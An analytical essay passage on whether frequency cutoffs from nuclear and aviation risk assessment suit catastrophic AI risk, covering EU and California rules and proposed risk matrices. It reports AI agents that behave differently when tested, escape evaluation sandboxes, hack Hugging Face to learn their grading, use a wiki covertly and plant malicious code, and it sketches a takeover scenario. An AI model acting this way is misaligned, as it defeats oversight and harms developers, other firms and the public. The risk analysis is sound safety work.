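Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. If a model can recognise a test, engineers cannot count its failure-free hours in the laboratory as they would a pump's, because a pump behaves the same way on a test bench as it does in service.

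### The incidents of 2026 as precursors

Precursor incidents can reveal more about a risk than a record without accidents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes several from the summer of 2026. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Some other OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

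Many AI safety researchers see these events as a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents' goals differed from what their developers intended. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun instead blames leaky "sandboxes", the closed environments that are supposed to contain agents during tests. Both explanations can be true, because a leak explains how the agents got out but not why they then attacked another company.

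An analyst would need the rest of the event sequence to estimate the frequency of a takeover from the incidents. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a sequence that Christiano considers possible. In this scenario, a group of AI agents gains effective control of the company that runs it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the US government.

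The incidents provide some data on how often agents break out, but none on the later steps. Suppose there are three serious breakouts a year. An analyst guesses that one in 100 leads to control of the company, that the agents then copy themselves out in a tenth of those cases, and that they overthrow the government in one in 100 of the cases where they do. The estimated frequency is then 3 in 100,000 per year, 60 times the lowest reactor cutoff. If each of the three guesses were ten times lower, the estimate would be 3 in 100 million per year, well below that cutoff. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose between the two sets of guesses.

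Using a cutoff here requires strong evidence. With three breakouts a year, the frequency of a takeover is below one in a million per year only if fewer than one in 3 million breakouts leads to a takeover. Showing that from experience alone would take about 9 million harmless breakouts. An analyst could instead argue from capability, for instance that today's agents could not run a company's computers for long without help from people. That may be the best available reason for confidence about a particular model, but someone has to check it again for the next model.

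The incidents are evidence against the claim that loss of control happens only in fiction, since people have now seen its early stages. They do not show that a takeover is likely. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were looking for information about their grades, which is very different from trying to take power. The companies can also repair the weaknesses that the agents found.

### Whether a frequency cutoff fits AI at all

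A frequency cutoff works best for events that happen at a steady rate in a system that does not change. Light aircraft crashes come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but catastrophic AI outcomes do not.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the usual methods do not carry over to AI. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep changing the system by retraining it and releasing new versions, and the system may develop ways of failing that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

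Analysts also have no agreed unit for the frequency of AI catastrophes. Aviation counts flight hours and the nuclear industry counts plant-years, but an AI analyst could count models, companies, years or tasks. Suppose each new advanced model has a one in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that screens out any risk below one in 100,000 per model would not analyse this one. If companies worldwide release 50 such models a year and all use that cutoff, none of them would analyse a risk with a combined frequency of one in 4,000 per year.

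Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a similar problem in the US space industry, where regulators replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since AI companies sell their services everywhere. Measuring risk over 12 months would suit company planning, but it would miss an attack that took several years to prepare.

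They also warn that if companies count only the risk their models add to a baseline that includes competitors' models, each company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's.

Engineers who lack a usable frequency estimate can instead decide what to analyse by starting from the worst plausible harm, as DOE does for accidents inside its nuclear facilities. AI companies do something similar with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

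### Likelihood in current AI rules

The two main sets of rules for advanced AI contain no numerical cutoff. Koessler and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires measures against the largest risks from general-purpose models to be proportionate and to take account of "their severity and probability".

The EU's Code of Practice for such models, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to comply. A company that signs it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It cannot drop any of these at the start, even if it considers the risk remote. It estimates probability and severity later, in numbers or in words, and compares the result with risk tiers that it defines itself, mainly by what the model can do. This order is sensible because the company has to look at each hazard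 before it judges the likelihood. The weak point is the last step, where the company has a lot of freedom to decide what is acceptable.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

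The law's terms "foreseeable" and "material" act as a likelihood test without a number. A developer who agreed with LeCun might argue that loss of control is not foreseeable, though this was easier to argue before agents broke out of OpenAI's evaluations. "Material" is more open to interpretation, because the law does not specify whether a one in 10,000 chance of a very large disaster would count.

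### Proposed thresholds for AI risk

A risk threshold states how likely a given harm may be before a company has to add safeguards or stop. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They say thresholds also let a company compare different dangers on one scale and put its effort where the risk is greatest. They point out that companies often ask only whether a capability could lead to disaster and ignore how likely that is, which can make the resulting limits too strict. These are the usual reasons for considering likelihood, and they are as sound for AI as for a chemical plant.

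They object to relying on such thresholds now because the estimates are too poor. A firm threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easy to do. The Los Alamos crash estimate dropped just below DOE's cutoff after favourable adjustments, which suggests how easily this can happen even with a fixed formula and decades of data.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not settle them. A company would use risk thresholds to help choose its capability thresholds, and would base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Regulators could check the risk estimates or require outside assessors. Other industries offer little guidance on where to set a risk threshold, because regulators' limits on the annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths range from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

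Wisakanto and colleagues propose a full method for assessing AI risk without precise probabilities. Assessors describe a chain of events that leads from a capability of the AI system to a harm in society. They place the outcome in one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood, most of them a factor of ten wide. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

| Likelihood of the outcome | Over 700 deaths | Over 40,000 deaths | Over 500 million deaths |
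|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The method has no single frequency below which it excludes every outcome. A disaster that would kill more than 500 million people is rated 6 even at odds of one in 100 million, the same as a likely accident with over 700 deaths. Assessors have to consider how bad an outcome would be before they can rate it.

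The method can understate the combined risk of many scenarios, because the final report gives the highest risk level in each group instead of adding the scenarios together. If assessors find 1,000 separate scenarios, each with a one in a million chance of killing 40,000 people, each one gets a 4, so the reported level is 4. Their combined chance of about one in 1,000 would get a 6. A careful reader could notice the problem in a table the assessors also produce, which counts the scenarios in each band. The method also still depends on judgement, because someone has to decide whether a chain of events that has never happened belongs at one in 1,000 or one in a million.

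### Compton's limit

Before the first nuclear test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, told the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck's account, the calculated chance was slightly lower. In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited this calculation as a precedent and urged AI companies to estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build one.

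Compton's limit was for a single test, not a year. The 2022 superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 is almost 1,300 times higher, and Christiano's estimate of a takeover within a year is about 33,000 times higher. Using Compton's limit to dismiss the risk from AI would therefore require rejecting nearly every published forecast.

Compton also used the number differently from an analyst who screens out rare events. A screening cutoff would have let the physicists skip studying the disaster, since most of them thought it very improbable. They studied it because it would have been total, and those who wanted to go ahead had to show that it would not happen.

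In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. This calculation was not really an estimate of frequency. If the physics was complete, it is a stronger argument against ignition than a probability of three in a million. But designers overlooked a reaction before the Castle Bravo test eight years later, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that the physics was complete.

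Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to Tegmark's proposal, because AI has no equivalent of the energy balance in burning air. A company could report a figure below Compton's limit of three in a million, but it could not yet show that it had met the limit, because nobody outside the company would have a good way to check the figure.
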